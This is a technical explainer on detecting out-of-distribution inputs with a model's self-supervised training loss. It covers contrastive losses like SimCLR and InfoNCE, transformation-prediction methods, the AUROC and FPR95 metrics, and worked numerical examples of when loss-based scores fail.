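# Using a model's self-supervised training loss to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and when it fails

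## Using a model's own loss to spot unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most models return an answer for every input, even when the right answer isn't one they can give. An animal classifier, for example, will label a photograph of a car as some animal. One family of detectors uses the model's training loss, which measures how badly the model does at its training task, in the hope that it stays low on familiar data and rises on everything else. These detectors appeal mainly because they need no labels, which are expensive, and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody can list in advance.

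Suppose a model trains on unlabelled photographs of cars. A program cuts two random crops from each photograph and mixes them with crops from the others, and the model has to match the crops that came from the same photograph. It can use features that two parts of one car photograph tend to share, such as the paint, the light and the shape of the bodywork. Nothing in training rewarded the model for registering ribs or lung tissue, so if it is given a chest X-ray, it may represent the two crops as no more similar to each other than to crops of cars, which raises the matching loss. An operator can use this to flag unfamiliar inputs by setting a limit on the loss and sending anything above it to a person. However, two grey crops among coloured ones could also be very easy to match, in which case the loss would stay low and the X-ray would not be flagged.

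The car photographs are in-distribution (ID), or "normal", inputs because they come from the same source as the training data. The X-ray is an OOD input, meaning one from a source or class that was absent from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, gives a stricter definition, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. It also counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a dog classifier, because the class has not changed. A loss computed without class labels may well rise on that photograph anyway, which is a false alarm by this definition. Related work is called anomaly detection, novelty detection or open-set recognition, and researchers often use these terms interchangeably, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly,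 Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

Matching crops is a self-supervised objective, a training task whose right answers come from the data itself rather than from human labels. The program that cut the crops has a record of which ones belong together. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) credits Golan and El-Yaniv with the first detector, in 2018, built on another such task, recognising which geometric transformation, such as a rotation, a program had applied to an image. Hojjati and colleagues give the same decision rule for every task. The detector computes an anomaly score for each input, where higher means more likely OOD, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold.

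### The SimCLR loss

The car model's task is a simplified form of SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* and that many later detectors use or adapt. Training goes in small batches. From each of the *N* images in a batch, SimCLR makes two views. A view is a transformed copy or a part of an input, here a random crop with further random changes, for instance to its colours. An encoder network *f* turns each view into a list of numbers, and a small second network *g*, the projection head, turns that list into another, the embedding *z*. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them:

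$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a view *i* whose partner from the same image is view *j*, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbf{1}_{[k\neq i]}\, \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The numerator contains the positive, the view that training pulls towards view *i*. The denominator sums over all 2*N* views in the batch. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{[k\neq i]}$ equals 1 when *k* differs from *i* and 0 otherwise, which excludes the comparison of view *i* with itself. This leaves the positive and 2(*N* − 1) negatives, the views of other images, which training pushes away. The temperature τ is a positive number that divides every similarity; a small τ exaggerates the differences between them.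 SimCLR averages the loss over every positive pair in both orders and trains *f* and *g* to reduce it. A contrastive loss is one that is low when two views of the same input have similar embeddings and views of different inputs do not. It can also be interpreted theoretically as an estimate related to the information that two views share.

As an invented example, suppose a batch has two images, so that each view has one positive and two negatives, and τ is 0.5. If a crop of a car has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each negative, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If a crop of the X-ray has similarity 0.6 to its partner and 0.5 to each negative, the loss is 0.97. The loss would be log 3, or 1.10, if all the similarities were equal, so the model barely distinguishes the X-ray's partner from the cars. With the same similarities and a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.0007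 for the car and 0.55 for the X-ray.

In that example, the X-ray's two crops were fairly similar to each other, but its loss was high because they were nearly as similar to the negatives. A contrastive loss therefore depends on both the input and its negatives, so scoring a single new image requires choosing where the negatives come from.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two metrics summarize how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. Suppose three car photographs have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, and three X-rays have losses of 0.7, 1.4 and 2.0.

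AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. With three cars as ID inputs and three X-rays as OOD inputs, there are nine pairs to compare. The X-rays at 0.7 and 1.4 each score higher than two of the cars, and the one at 2.0 scores higher than all three. The X-ray therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 78%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explained.

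FPR95, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. With only three cars, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold must be just above 1.5. Two of the three X-rays fall below it, so FPR95 is 67%. It is this high mostly because of one odd car photograph. This is typical, because FPR95 depends on the worst-scoring ID inputs, while AUROC depends on all of them. AUROC can also change when FPR95 doesn't. If the X-ray at 0.7 had scored 0.1 instead, AUROC would drop to 56% and FPR95 would stay at 67%.

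Papers define the second figure, FPR95, in two ways. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) and the 2025 survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* use the definition above. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the six losses above, this gives 33% instead of 67%. Anyone comparing FPR95 across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

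### Reading the loss or reading the features

OOD detectors use self-supervision in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some use the training loss itself, or something very close to it, as the anomaly score. Others use the loss only to train the network, then compute a different score from the network's features, the internal numbers it produces for each input.

Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues (2021) write in *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* that "our training loss is also our anomaly score". De Haan and Löwe (2021) also use the training loss as the score in *Contrastive Predictive Coding for Anomaly Detection and Segmentation*. They compute a contrastive loss for each image patch, which also shows which part of the image is abnormal. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2020), the network predicts which permutation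 was applied to a video, and the score is the prediction error, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. According to *Deep Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2020), most detectors trained on a substitute task based their anomaly score on that task's loss.

Many of the best-known contrastive detectors do not use their training loss to score inputs. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) trains with a SimCLR-type loss but scores each image by its similarity to the nearest training image, multiplied by the length of its embedding. Unlike with a loss, a high score means the image is familiar. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also takes its embeddings from SimCLR, then links the in-distribution samples in a graph and groups them into clusters. Results like these are evidence about what the network learned, but not that its loss would have detected the unfamiliar inputs.

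When a loss-based detector fails, the same network's features may still distinguish OOD inputs from normal ones. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (Sohn, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared two scores from a network trained to recognise rotations. One was the probability that its classifier gave to the right rotation, which falls as the loss rises. The other came from a density estimate fitted to the network's features. Averaged over five image data sets, AUROC was 83.1% for the classifier and 86.6% for the density estimate. On photographs of faces, where people without eyeglasses were normal and those with eyeglasses were OOD, the figures were 51.4% and 77.4%. The features therefore carried information about the glasses, but the classifier's score was barely better than chance, probably because glasses don't make it harder to recognise that a face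 is upright.

### Far, near and adjacent OOD

How hard the job is depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs turn up. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, distinguish three grades:

- Far OOD inputs differ from the training data in both subject and style. A model that trained on handwritten digits meets colour photographs of animals and vehicles.
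- Near OOD inputs are of new classes but similar in subject and style. A model that trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, meets CIFAR-100, small photographs of a hundred other things.
- Adjacent OOD inputs are unseen classes drawn from the same pool of data as the training classes. A model that trained on faces with certain expressions meets the same faces with a new one.

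There is no fixed line between near and far OOD data. Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, by how difficult they were for detectors, because similarity of meaning was too ambiguous. They classed iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, as far. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* sorts by meaning and lists iNaturalist as near. Readers therefore need to know which data sets were used to interpret a claim of good "near OOD" performance.

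Adjacent OOD is more clearly defined, and unlabelled methods do worst on it. For a network trained on cars, an adjacent OOD input is a car of a kind it has not seen. Yang and colleagues tested this with a data set of 196 car models, each as specific as "2012 Tesla Model S". They held out a random quarter of the car models as OOD and trained SimCLR on the rest. Scoring inputs by distance to the nearest training features gave an AUROC of 52.5% and an FPR95 of 94.0%, both close to chance. A plain classifier trained with labels did better, at 69.2% and 88.8%, but was still hardly usable for flagging unfamiliar inputs. The SimCLR scores were feature distances, so they are only indirect evidence about the loss. Still, if the features barely separate one car model from another, a loss computed from them has little information with which to distinguish them.

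Detecting held-out classes from the same domain remains "largely unsolved", according to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), which studies models trained on a single kind of image. In its tests, at a 95% true-positive rate, the teacher model used to guide training had a false-positive rate of 1.09% on images from other domains and 81.21% on held-out classes from the same domain.

### The two halves of the assumption

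A loss-based detector works only if the model does its training task well on ID inputs it was not trained on, and that skill does not carry over to OOD inputs. In their survey, Salehi and colleagues state both conditions for autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder should rebuild unseen normal inputs as precisely as the training data, and unseen abnormal inputs less precisely. They add that these assumptions do not always hold. Shifting a perfectly rebuilt image by a single pixel is enough to make the error large. In *NeuCoReClass AD*, Sánchez-Ferrera, Mori and colleagues (2025) require only that what the model learned from normal data should generalise "more consistently" to new normal samples than to anomalous ones. Under this weaker condition, the loss on a new car photograph can be well above the training loss, provided the loss on the X-ray is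 higher still.

Sometimes this works much as intended. Qiu and colleagues plotted the scores of anomalous time series and of normal ones that the model had not trained on. The two histograms looked alike before training, and training on normal data clearly separated them.

The same method did worse in wider tests. Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues ran it on 144 detection problems built from a public archive of time series. Its mean AUROC was 70.2% when one class counted as normal and 61.1% when all but one did. Their own method, which combines three training tasks and scores inputs using the tasks' losses (with the contrastive loss modified), reached 73.2% and 66.6%. They think the second setting is harder because the normal data is more varied.

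A mediocre AUROC doesn't show whether the model has high loss on familiar inputs or low loss on unfamiliar ones, and either can happen without the other. Among the six losses, the car photograph's 1.5 is the first kind of failure, because the car is ordinary and the model still does its task badly on it. If an X-ray had scored 0.1, that would have been the second kind, however well the model handled cars. More photographs or better training may lower the car's loss, but they give no reason to expect the X-ray's loss to rise. It may fall further if what the model learns about edges and contrast also works for X-rays.

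## What a contrastive loss measures and what the score assumes

Whether the loss should rise on an unfamiliar input depends on what the loss estimates. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the contrastive loss InfoNCE, which has the same form as SimCLR's, and showed that a model with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss has learned a ratio of two probabilities. The ratio describes how well one part of an input identifies another part, not how probable the whole input is, and it is undefined for inputs that the training distribution never produces.

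### The density ratio

InfoNCE trains a model to pick the view that matches a context *c*, which is one part of an input, from *N* candidates. The matching view, called the positive, is drawn from *p*(*x* | *c*), the distribution of views that accompany this context. The other *N* − 1 candidates, called negatives, are drawn from *p*(*x*), the distribution of views across all contexts.

The model uses a function *f*, called the critic, to give each candidate a number *f*(*x*, *c*) greater than zero. In SimCLR, *f* is exp(sim/τ), so the fraction inside the logarithm of the loss is the positive's share of the sum of these numbers over all candidates. Each candidate's share is the model's probability that it is the positive.

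To find the best critic, suppose that someone knew both distributions. If candidate *i* were the positive, the probability of seeing this set of candidates would be *p*(*x*ᵢ | *c*) multiplied by *p*(*x*ₗ) for each of the others. Before anyone looks at them, all candidates are equally likely to be the positive, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(i \mid X, c) = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)\prod_{l \neq i} p(x_l)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(x_j \mid c)\prod_{l \neq j} p(x_l)}$$

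Dividing the top and bottom by the product of *p*(*x*ₗ) over all *N* candidates leaves

$$P(i \mid X, c) = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(x_j \mid c)/p(x_j)}$$

The average loss is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The model's probability for candidate *i* is *f*(*x*ᵢ, *c*) divided by the sum of *f* over all candidates. It matches the expression above when

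$$f(x, c) \propto \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$$

The constant of proportionality can differ between contexts, because it cancels when the model computes the shares. The best critic does not depend on the number of negatives.

The density ratio is how many times more common a view is alongside this context than in general. A ratio of 1 means the context gives no information about the view, and a ratio of 50 means it gives a lot. Van den Oord and colleagues approximate the loss on one pair, with the best critic and a ratio of *r*, as log(1 + (*N* − 1)/*r*). A low loss therefore means one part of the input makes the other much easier to identify.

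The mutual information between two views is also at least log *N* minus the average loss over the training data. Mutual information measures how much knowing one view reduces uncertainty about the other. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) gives an exact equation for a loss that runs in both directions between two views. That loss equals minus twice the mutual information between the embeddings, plus two terms for the mismatch between the real distribution of embedding pairs and smoothed versions of it. So the average loss can be high because the mismatch is large, even if the views share a lot of information.

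### A rare input can be easier to match

An invented example shows how far this is from measuring probability. Suppose that 90% of the car photographs show red cars and 10% show green ones, and that a crop reveals only the colour. Two crops of one photograph always match. The ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for a red car and 1/0.1, or 10, for a green one. With three random negatives and the best critic, the loss averages 1.30 for red cars and 0.20 for green ones. Green cars are nine times rarer, but their lower loss makes them look far more normal, because random negatives are rarely green.

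SimCLR can only approximate this critic. At a temperature of 0.5, the highest possible value of exp(sim/τ) is about 55 times the lowest, whereas a true density ratio can be zero or enormous. But the reversed order in the example would remain even in a perfect model tested on its own training distribution, so it does not come from poor training.

Many definitions of OOD inputs are based on *p*(*x*) itself. *AP-OOD* (2026), for example, counts an input as OOD if its density under the training distribution is below a threshold, and adds that a good score should ideally preserve the ranking by density. There is no general reason to expect a contrastive loss to preserve that ranking, even where the derivation holds exactly.

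### Training does not fix the loss on OOD inputs

The derivation takes every average over the training distribution. For a model trained on cars, views of a chest X-ray have practically zero probability, both on their own and alongside any context. The ratio is effectively zero divided by zero, so the critic has no correct value to approach.

If the trained network's embeddings were changed only for inputs that never occur in the training distribution, the average training loss would stay the same, so the training objective doesn't favour one such change over another. For example, one change could give both crops of every X-ray the same embedding, pointing away from the embeddings of the cars, which would make the loss on X-rays very low. Another could make the embeddings of the two crops point in opposite directions, which would make the loss very high.

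Real networks are less arbitrary than this, but how they generalize to new images depends on the architecture, the transformations and the training. A high loss on OOD inputs is therefore expected on empirical grounds but not guaranteed.

Proofs that connect training tasks to anomaly detection have to add an assumption about the anomalies. *Deep Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* starts with the goal of making normal and anomalous data as different as possible in the joint distribution of images and embeddings. This goal splits into four terms:

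- the mutual information between normal images and their embeddings
- the entropy, or spread, of the normal embeddings
- a cross-entropy between the embeddings of normal and anomalous images
- a constant that depends only on the data

The cross-entropy can't be computed without anomalies. The paper drops it by assuming that anomalous inputs are unlikely to land where normal embeddings lie. The first two terms then give a lower bound on the goal, and normal data is enough to train on. But this assumes much of what the builder of a detector needs to find out, which is whether anomalies land among the normal embeddings.

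The expectation often holds. Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, tested it on driving videos with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts the embedding of one part or view of an input from another. They kept a large video encoder fixed and trained a small predictor on clips from the nuScenes data set to recover the embedding of a full clip from that of a partly masked copy. The predictor's error separated clips in two other data sets from nuScenes clips with an AUROC of 96.5%. A score from the same encoder without the trained predictor got 45%, so training on nuScenes did produce the higher error on the other data sets.

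Within nuScenes, however, the error was nearly useless for finding clips that people had marked as worth reviewing, such as reckless driving. Its AUROC was 53.3%, compared with 66.3% for a classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings. The test had only 83 clips, 20 of them marked, and a clip worth reviewing is not always improbable. This loss also has no negatives, so the effect in the colour example can't explain the poor result. Pavuluri and colleagues suggest that the predictor lowers its loss mainly by learning what all nuScenes footage has in common, which does little to help it detect odd events in that footage.

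### How the negatives can hide an unfamiliar input

The loss on a single input depends on two similarities, which detectors can also measure separately: the in-similarity, between views of the input itself, and the out-similarity, between those views and reference ID inputs. If the positive has similarity *s* and each of *M* negatives has similarity *n*, the SimCLR loss simplifies to

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + M\,e^{-(s-n)/\tau}\right)$$

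The loss depends only on the gap between *s* and *n*, so an input with *s* = 0.9 and *n* = 0.1 has the same loss as one with *s* = 0.5 and *n* = −0.3.

Take a temperature of 0.5 and three negatives, all of them photographs of cars, and consider three test inputs with invented similarities:

- **A car photograph.** The positive has similarity 0.9 and each negative 0.1. The exponentials are 6.05 for the positive and 1.22 for each negative, so the positive's share is 6.05/9.71, or 62%, and the loss is 0.47.
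- **A chest X-ray.** Its crops resemble each other less, with similarity 0.4, and have the same 0.1 with each car. The share falls to 38% and the loss rises to 0.97. A threshold of 0.8 would catch it.
- **A photograph of clear sky.** Its two crops are almost identical, with similarity 0.95, and each has similarity −0.2 with the cars. The share is 77% and the loss is 0.26.

The sky looks more normal than the car, so any threshold low enough to flag the sky would also flag the car. Most of this difference comes from the negatives, and little of it from the close match between the sky's crops. If the sky's similarity to the cars had been 0.1, its loss would have been 0.44. If the car photograph had kept its similarity of 0.9 between crops but had −0.2 with the negatives, its loss would have been 0.29.

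When the detector scores a new input against ID negatives, the negative term lowers the loss of any input that is unlike the training data, which is exactly what the detector should flag. The term also raises the loss of inputs that closely resemble the training data. A very typical car, with similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.6 to each negative, has a loss of 0.97, the same as the X-ray. This car is in the same position as the red cars in the earlier example.

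An input falls into one of four cases, depending on whether its views agree and whether it is as close to the reference data as ID inputs usually are. The table gives the loss for each case, with the same temperature and number of negatives.

| | As close to the reference data as ID inputs (0.1) | Further from the reference data (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Views agree (0.9 or 0.95)** | 0.47: accepted, whether the input is ID or an OOD input that resembles ID data | 0.26: accepted, with a lower loss than ID inputs |
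| **Views disagree (0.4)** | 0.97: flagged | 0.64: flagged only if the threshold is strict |

The loss works as intended only in the bottom left cell. An input in the bottom right is unusual in both respects, yet its loss is lower than that of an input that is unusual only because its views disagree. In the top right, a detector could flag the sky from its out-similarity alone, but subtracting the out-similarity from the in-similarity makes the sky look more normal. The top left is harder to fix because a car of an unseen model may have the same two similarities as a familiar car, in which case no score computed from them can separate the two cars.

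The problem is smaller when only part of the input is abnormal. De Haan and Löwe looked for defects in photographs of industrial products by testing whether each patch matched a neighbouring patch. They took the negatives from normal training images because the test images might contain defects. If a scratch is small, the neighbouring patch is usually normal, and its similarity to the negatives stays at its usual level. Any rise in the loss then comes from the mismatch between the scratched patch and its surroundings. Their AUROC averaged 90.1% over 15 kinds of product and texture, ranging from 64.1% for capsules to 99.8% for bottles. When a model trained on cars is given an X-ray, every patch is unfamiliar, so there is no normal neighbouring patch to compare against.

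### Alignment and uniformity

How often OOD inputs end up far from the reference data depends on how the training data fills the space of embeddings. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what a contrastive loss does to that space. They treat each embedding as a point on a sphere, since cosine similarity ignores length. As the number of negatives *M* grows, the average loss minus log *M* approaches

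$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\mathrm{pos}}}\left[f(x)^{\top} f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\, e^{f(x^-)^{\top} f(x)/\tau}\right]$$

Here *f* is the encoder, *p*<sub>pos</sub> is the distribution of positive pairs, and *p*<sub>data</sub> is the distribution of the training data. The first term is lowest when the two views of every input have the same embedding, which Wang and Isola call alignment. The second is lowest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity. Both terms are averages over training data, so they do not specify how close together the embeddings of an OOD input's views should be, or where on the sphere they should lie.

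In an experiment with encoders that place CIFAR-10 images on a circle, the contrastive encoder spread held-out images more evenly than an untrained encoder or one trained with labels.

*Shared Gaussianization* (2026) proves that the even spread is the only distribution that minimises the second term. Its proof uses the fact that if points cover a sphere evenly, the average of exp(sim/τ) to all of them is the same from every position. So with perfect uniformity and many random ID negatives, the negative term would be the same for every input, familiar or not. The right-hand column of the table would disappear, and the loss would depend only on how well an input's views agree. The clear sky would still pass as ID because its crops match so well, but being unlike a car would no longer lower its loss.

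Wang and Isola point out that no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on a finite data set, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to a single point, and a finite number of points can't cover a sphere. An OOD input can fall in the gaps between these points.

These gaps help a detector that scores distance or density in the feature space, but could hurt one that scores the contrastive loss. Sohn and colleagues object to uniformity because, if normal embeddings cover the sphere, every outlier is close to a normal input. They therefore train for less uniform embeddings, which leave outliers isolated. But an isolated outlier also has low similarity to the negatives, which could lower its contrastive loss. Anyone who borrows a training recipe from a feature-based detector should retest it before using the loss as the score.

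Experiments with feature scores are consistent with the objection to uniformity. In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) trained a contrastive model on CIFAR-100 and fitted a density estimate to its features without labels. AUROC was 30.7% when the OOD inputs were handwritten digits, which means the digits usually scored as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images. They concluded that contrastive training without labels makes it hard to group ID data together. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographed house numbers as OOD, the same method reached 57.4%, while a distance score that used class labels reached 90.8% with the same kind of model.

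### Where the network does record density

An encoder that spreads its training data evenly over the embedding space has to give more space to common kinds of input. If 90% of the photographs show red cars, red cars get 90% of the space, so small differences between them move the embedding a long way. How far the embedding moves when an input changes slightly is therefore a clue to the density of the training data around that input.

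Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, turned this clue into a score for JEPAs, a family in which they include SimCLR. They use the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each number in the embedding changes when each pixel changes slightly. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the stretching factors in different directions, and the score adds up their logarithms:

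$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_{k} \log \sigma_k\!\left(J_f(x)\right)$$

A high score means that the input is probable, so its sign must be flipped to use it as an anomaly score. On synthetic data with a known density, the correlation between the score and the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. Large pretrained image models also gave lower scores to galaxy images than to ordinary photographs. So a network can carry information about density even though its loss doesn't measure density. In the colour example, this score should rank the red cars as more familiar, which is the opposite of the loss's ranking. *LeCellModel* (2026) already uses the score as a stand-in for density in single-cell gene-expression data.

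The theory behind the score requires that training has fully minimised the loss and that the embeddings have a Gaussian distribution, which in high dimensions is nearly the same as an even spread on a sphere. LeJEPA is designed to produce this distribution, and its loss includes a term that tests whether the embeddings are Gaussian with equal spread in all directions. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 64-dimensional embeddings that passed this test while filling only 48 dimensions. They also found that LeJEPA's trained encoders do not produce the intended distribution. The score is therefore an approximation on training data, and for a galaxy image it again depends on how the encoder behaves outside that data.

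The score also reflects the encoder's training data, which may differ from what the operator considers normal. In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by density using DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million images. Of the 25 images with the lowest density, 60% were birds and 24% were planes. Many were ostriches and stealth aircraft, which Park and Um describe as often underrepresented in web-scale data. An operator whose normal inputs include ostriches would get false alarms from a score based on this encoder.

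The length of an embedding, which cosine similarity discards, is a signal that takes less compute to obtain. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that unexpected inputs tend to have shorter embeddings. Das and Chaudhari explain why this should happen in LeJEPA, whose loss depends on length. If all views of an image have embeddings of the same length, the loss from their disagreement is proportional to the square of that length. Training can therefore reduce the loss by giving short embeddings to images whose views disagree.

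One study tested embedding length as an anomaly score, using an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs with the study's own replacement for LeJEPA's Gaussian term. This score uses no negatives, so an input's dissimilarity to the reference data doesn't directly affect it. AUROC was between 80% and 95% for images such as galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. But the score missed mild blur and changes of contrast, because the training transformations had made the encoder insensitive to them.

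## Choosing a training objective whose loss can score one input

The SimCLR loss of an image depends on the other images in its batch, because they supply the negatives. This does little harm in training, where each image appears in many different batches. A detector, however, needs a single score for each new image.

Suppose that two crops of a green car have similarity 0.9, the temperature is 0.5 and there are three negatives. If the negatives are red cars, each with similarity −0.1 to the green car, the loss is 0.34. If they are other green cars, each with similarity 0.7, the loss is 1.10. The loss of an OOD input can also change with the negatives. If two crops of an X-ray have similarity 0.6, the loss is 0.47 when the negatives are cars with similarity −0.2 and 1.24 when they are other X-rays with similarity 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept the X-ray in a batch of cars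 but flag it in a batch of X-rays.

The loss also depends on batch size. When all similarities are equal, it is 1.39 with three negatives and 5.55 with 255, so scores from a smaller final batch are not comparable with the rest. Rescaling can also make a score depend on other inputs. The video detector in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Visual Anomaly Detection* subtracts the lowest loss in the test set and divides by the range, so one extreme video changes the scores of all the others. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold can flag different videos depending on what else is in the test set.

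Detectors such as CSI avoid the problem by scoring features instead of the loss. An operator who wants to use the loss can either store a fixed set of in-distribution negatives or choose an objective whose loss can be computed from the input alone.

### Predicting the transformation

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, used a task that involves no other images. They combined flips, shifts and rotations into 72 transformations and trained a classifier to recognise which one a program had applied. With *K* transformations *T*₁, …, *T*ₖ, the average loss on an image *x* is

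$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k\big(T_k(x)\big)$$

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to transformation *k*. To score a new image, the detector applies every transformation, runs the classifier on each result and averages the errors. Guessing gives log *K*, or 4.28 for 72 transformations.

Golan and El-Yaniv used two scores, neither of which was exactly this loss. The simpler one was the average probability the classifier gave to the right transformation. For their main score, they fitted a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how lists of probabilities vary, to the classifier's outputs on training images, then measured how likely a new image's outputs were under it. The simpler score did only slightly worse. Both scores are high for normal images, so their signs must be flipped to make them anomaly scores.

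The average probability can rank images differently from the loss. Suppose there are four rotations and, for one image, the classifier gives the right rotation a probability of 0.9 three times and 0.001 once. The average probability is 0.68 and the average loss is 1.81. For a second image, it gives the right rotation 0.5 every time, and the averages are 0.50 and 0.69. The first image looks more normal by average probability but much less normal by loss, because the logarithm heavily penalises a single confident mistake.

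In 2018, Golan and El-Yaniv tested their method by training on one class at a time and treating the remaining classes as OOD, a test known as one-vs-rest. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method they tested. On photographs of cats and dogs, it averaged 88.8%, compared with 52.5% for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it reached 93.5%, only slightly better than the 92.8% of a classical method run on raw pixels.

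They also showed how the task can fail. With handwritten 8s as normal and 3s as OOD, they trained a classifier to distinguish digits from their mirror images. AUROC was only 64.6%, because an 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so the classifier had little to learn. AUROC rose to 95.7% when they made the 3s normal and the 8s OOD. It was 91.9% when they kept the 8s as normal but used a sideways shift instead of the flip. Rotation prediction has the same weakness. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Visual Anomaly Detection* found it the best of six training tasks on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, but warned that it would fail for objects that look the same when rotated.

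In another experiment, Golan and El-Yaniv tested whether the classifier had learned what the normal class looked like. They trained it on 3s, then gradually altered pictures of 0s to make them score as more normal. After 200 steps, the 0s resembled 3s. This is good evidence for simple digits, but it doesn't show that classifiers learn equally specific features from photographs.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) reported in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that self-supervision outperformed fully supervised methods on difficult outliers close to the training distribution. That result may not extend to adjacent OOD inputs, since SimCLR features did worse than a classifier trained with labels in the test on unseen car models.

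### Transformation prediction for tables and text

Rotating a row of a table makes no sense. Bergman and Hoshen therefore used random affine transformations, which multiply the row by a matrix and add a constant vector. They called the resulting method GOAD and introduced it in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* (2020). As Salehi and colleagues describe it, GOAD averages the features of all training rows under each transformation *m* to find a centre *c*ₘ, and then converts distances from the centres into probabilities:

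$$P\big(m' \mid T_m(x)\big) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(T_m(x)) - c_{m'}\rVert^2}}{\sum_{\hat m} e^{-\lVert f(T_m(x)) - c_{\hat m}\rVert^2}}$$

Training can minimise either the cross-entropy of these probabilities or a triplet loss, which reaches zero once every transformed row is closer to its own centre than to any other by a chosen margin. The score is the average probability of the correct transformation, so a high value again means a normal row.

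This formula depends only on the differences between squared distances. If there are two centres, and a transformed row lies at squared distance 100 from the right one and 105 from the other, the right transformation still gets a probability of 99.3%. A row that is far from all the training data can therefore pass as normal.

Using distances seems to matter less than the task. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) replaced the distances with an ordinary classifier and got similar results on four data sets. F1 fell from 98.9% to 95.0% on network-intrusion data and rose from 52.0% to 54.8% on heart-arrhythmia data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies) and recall (the share of anomalies that the detector flags). Unlike AUROC, it depends on a threshold.

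GOAD is very sensitive to its settings. *Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (2023) tested three configurations on several data sets. On thyroid data, their F1 scores were 72.5%, 17.2% and 32.9%. On spoken vowels, they scored 31.1%, 78.6% and 72.6%, so the best configuration for the thyroid data was the worst for the vowels. An operator without labelled anomalies would have no direct way to find the right configuration.

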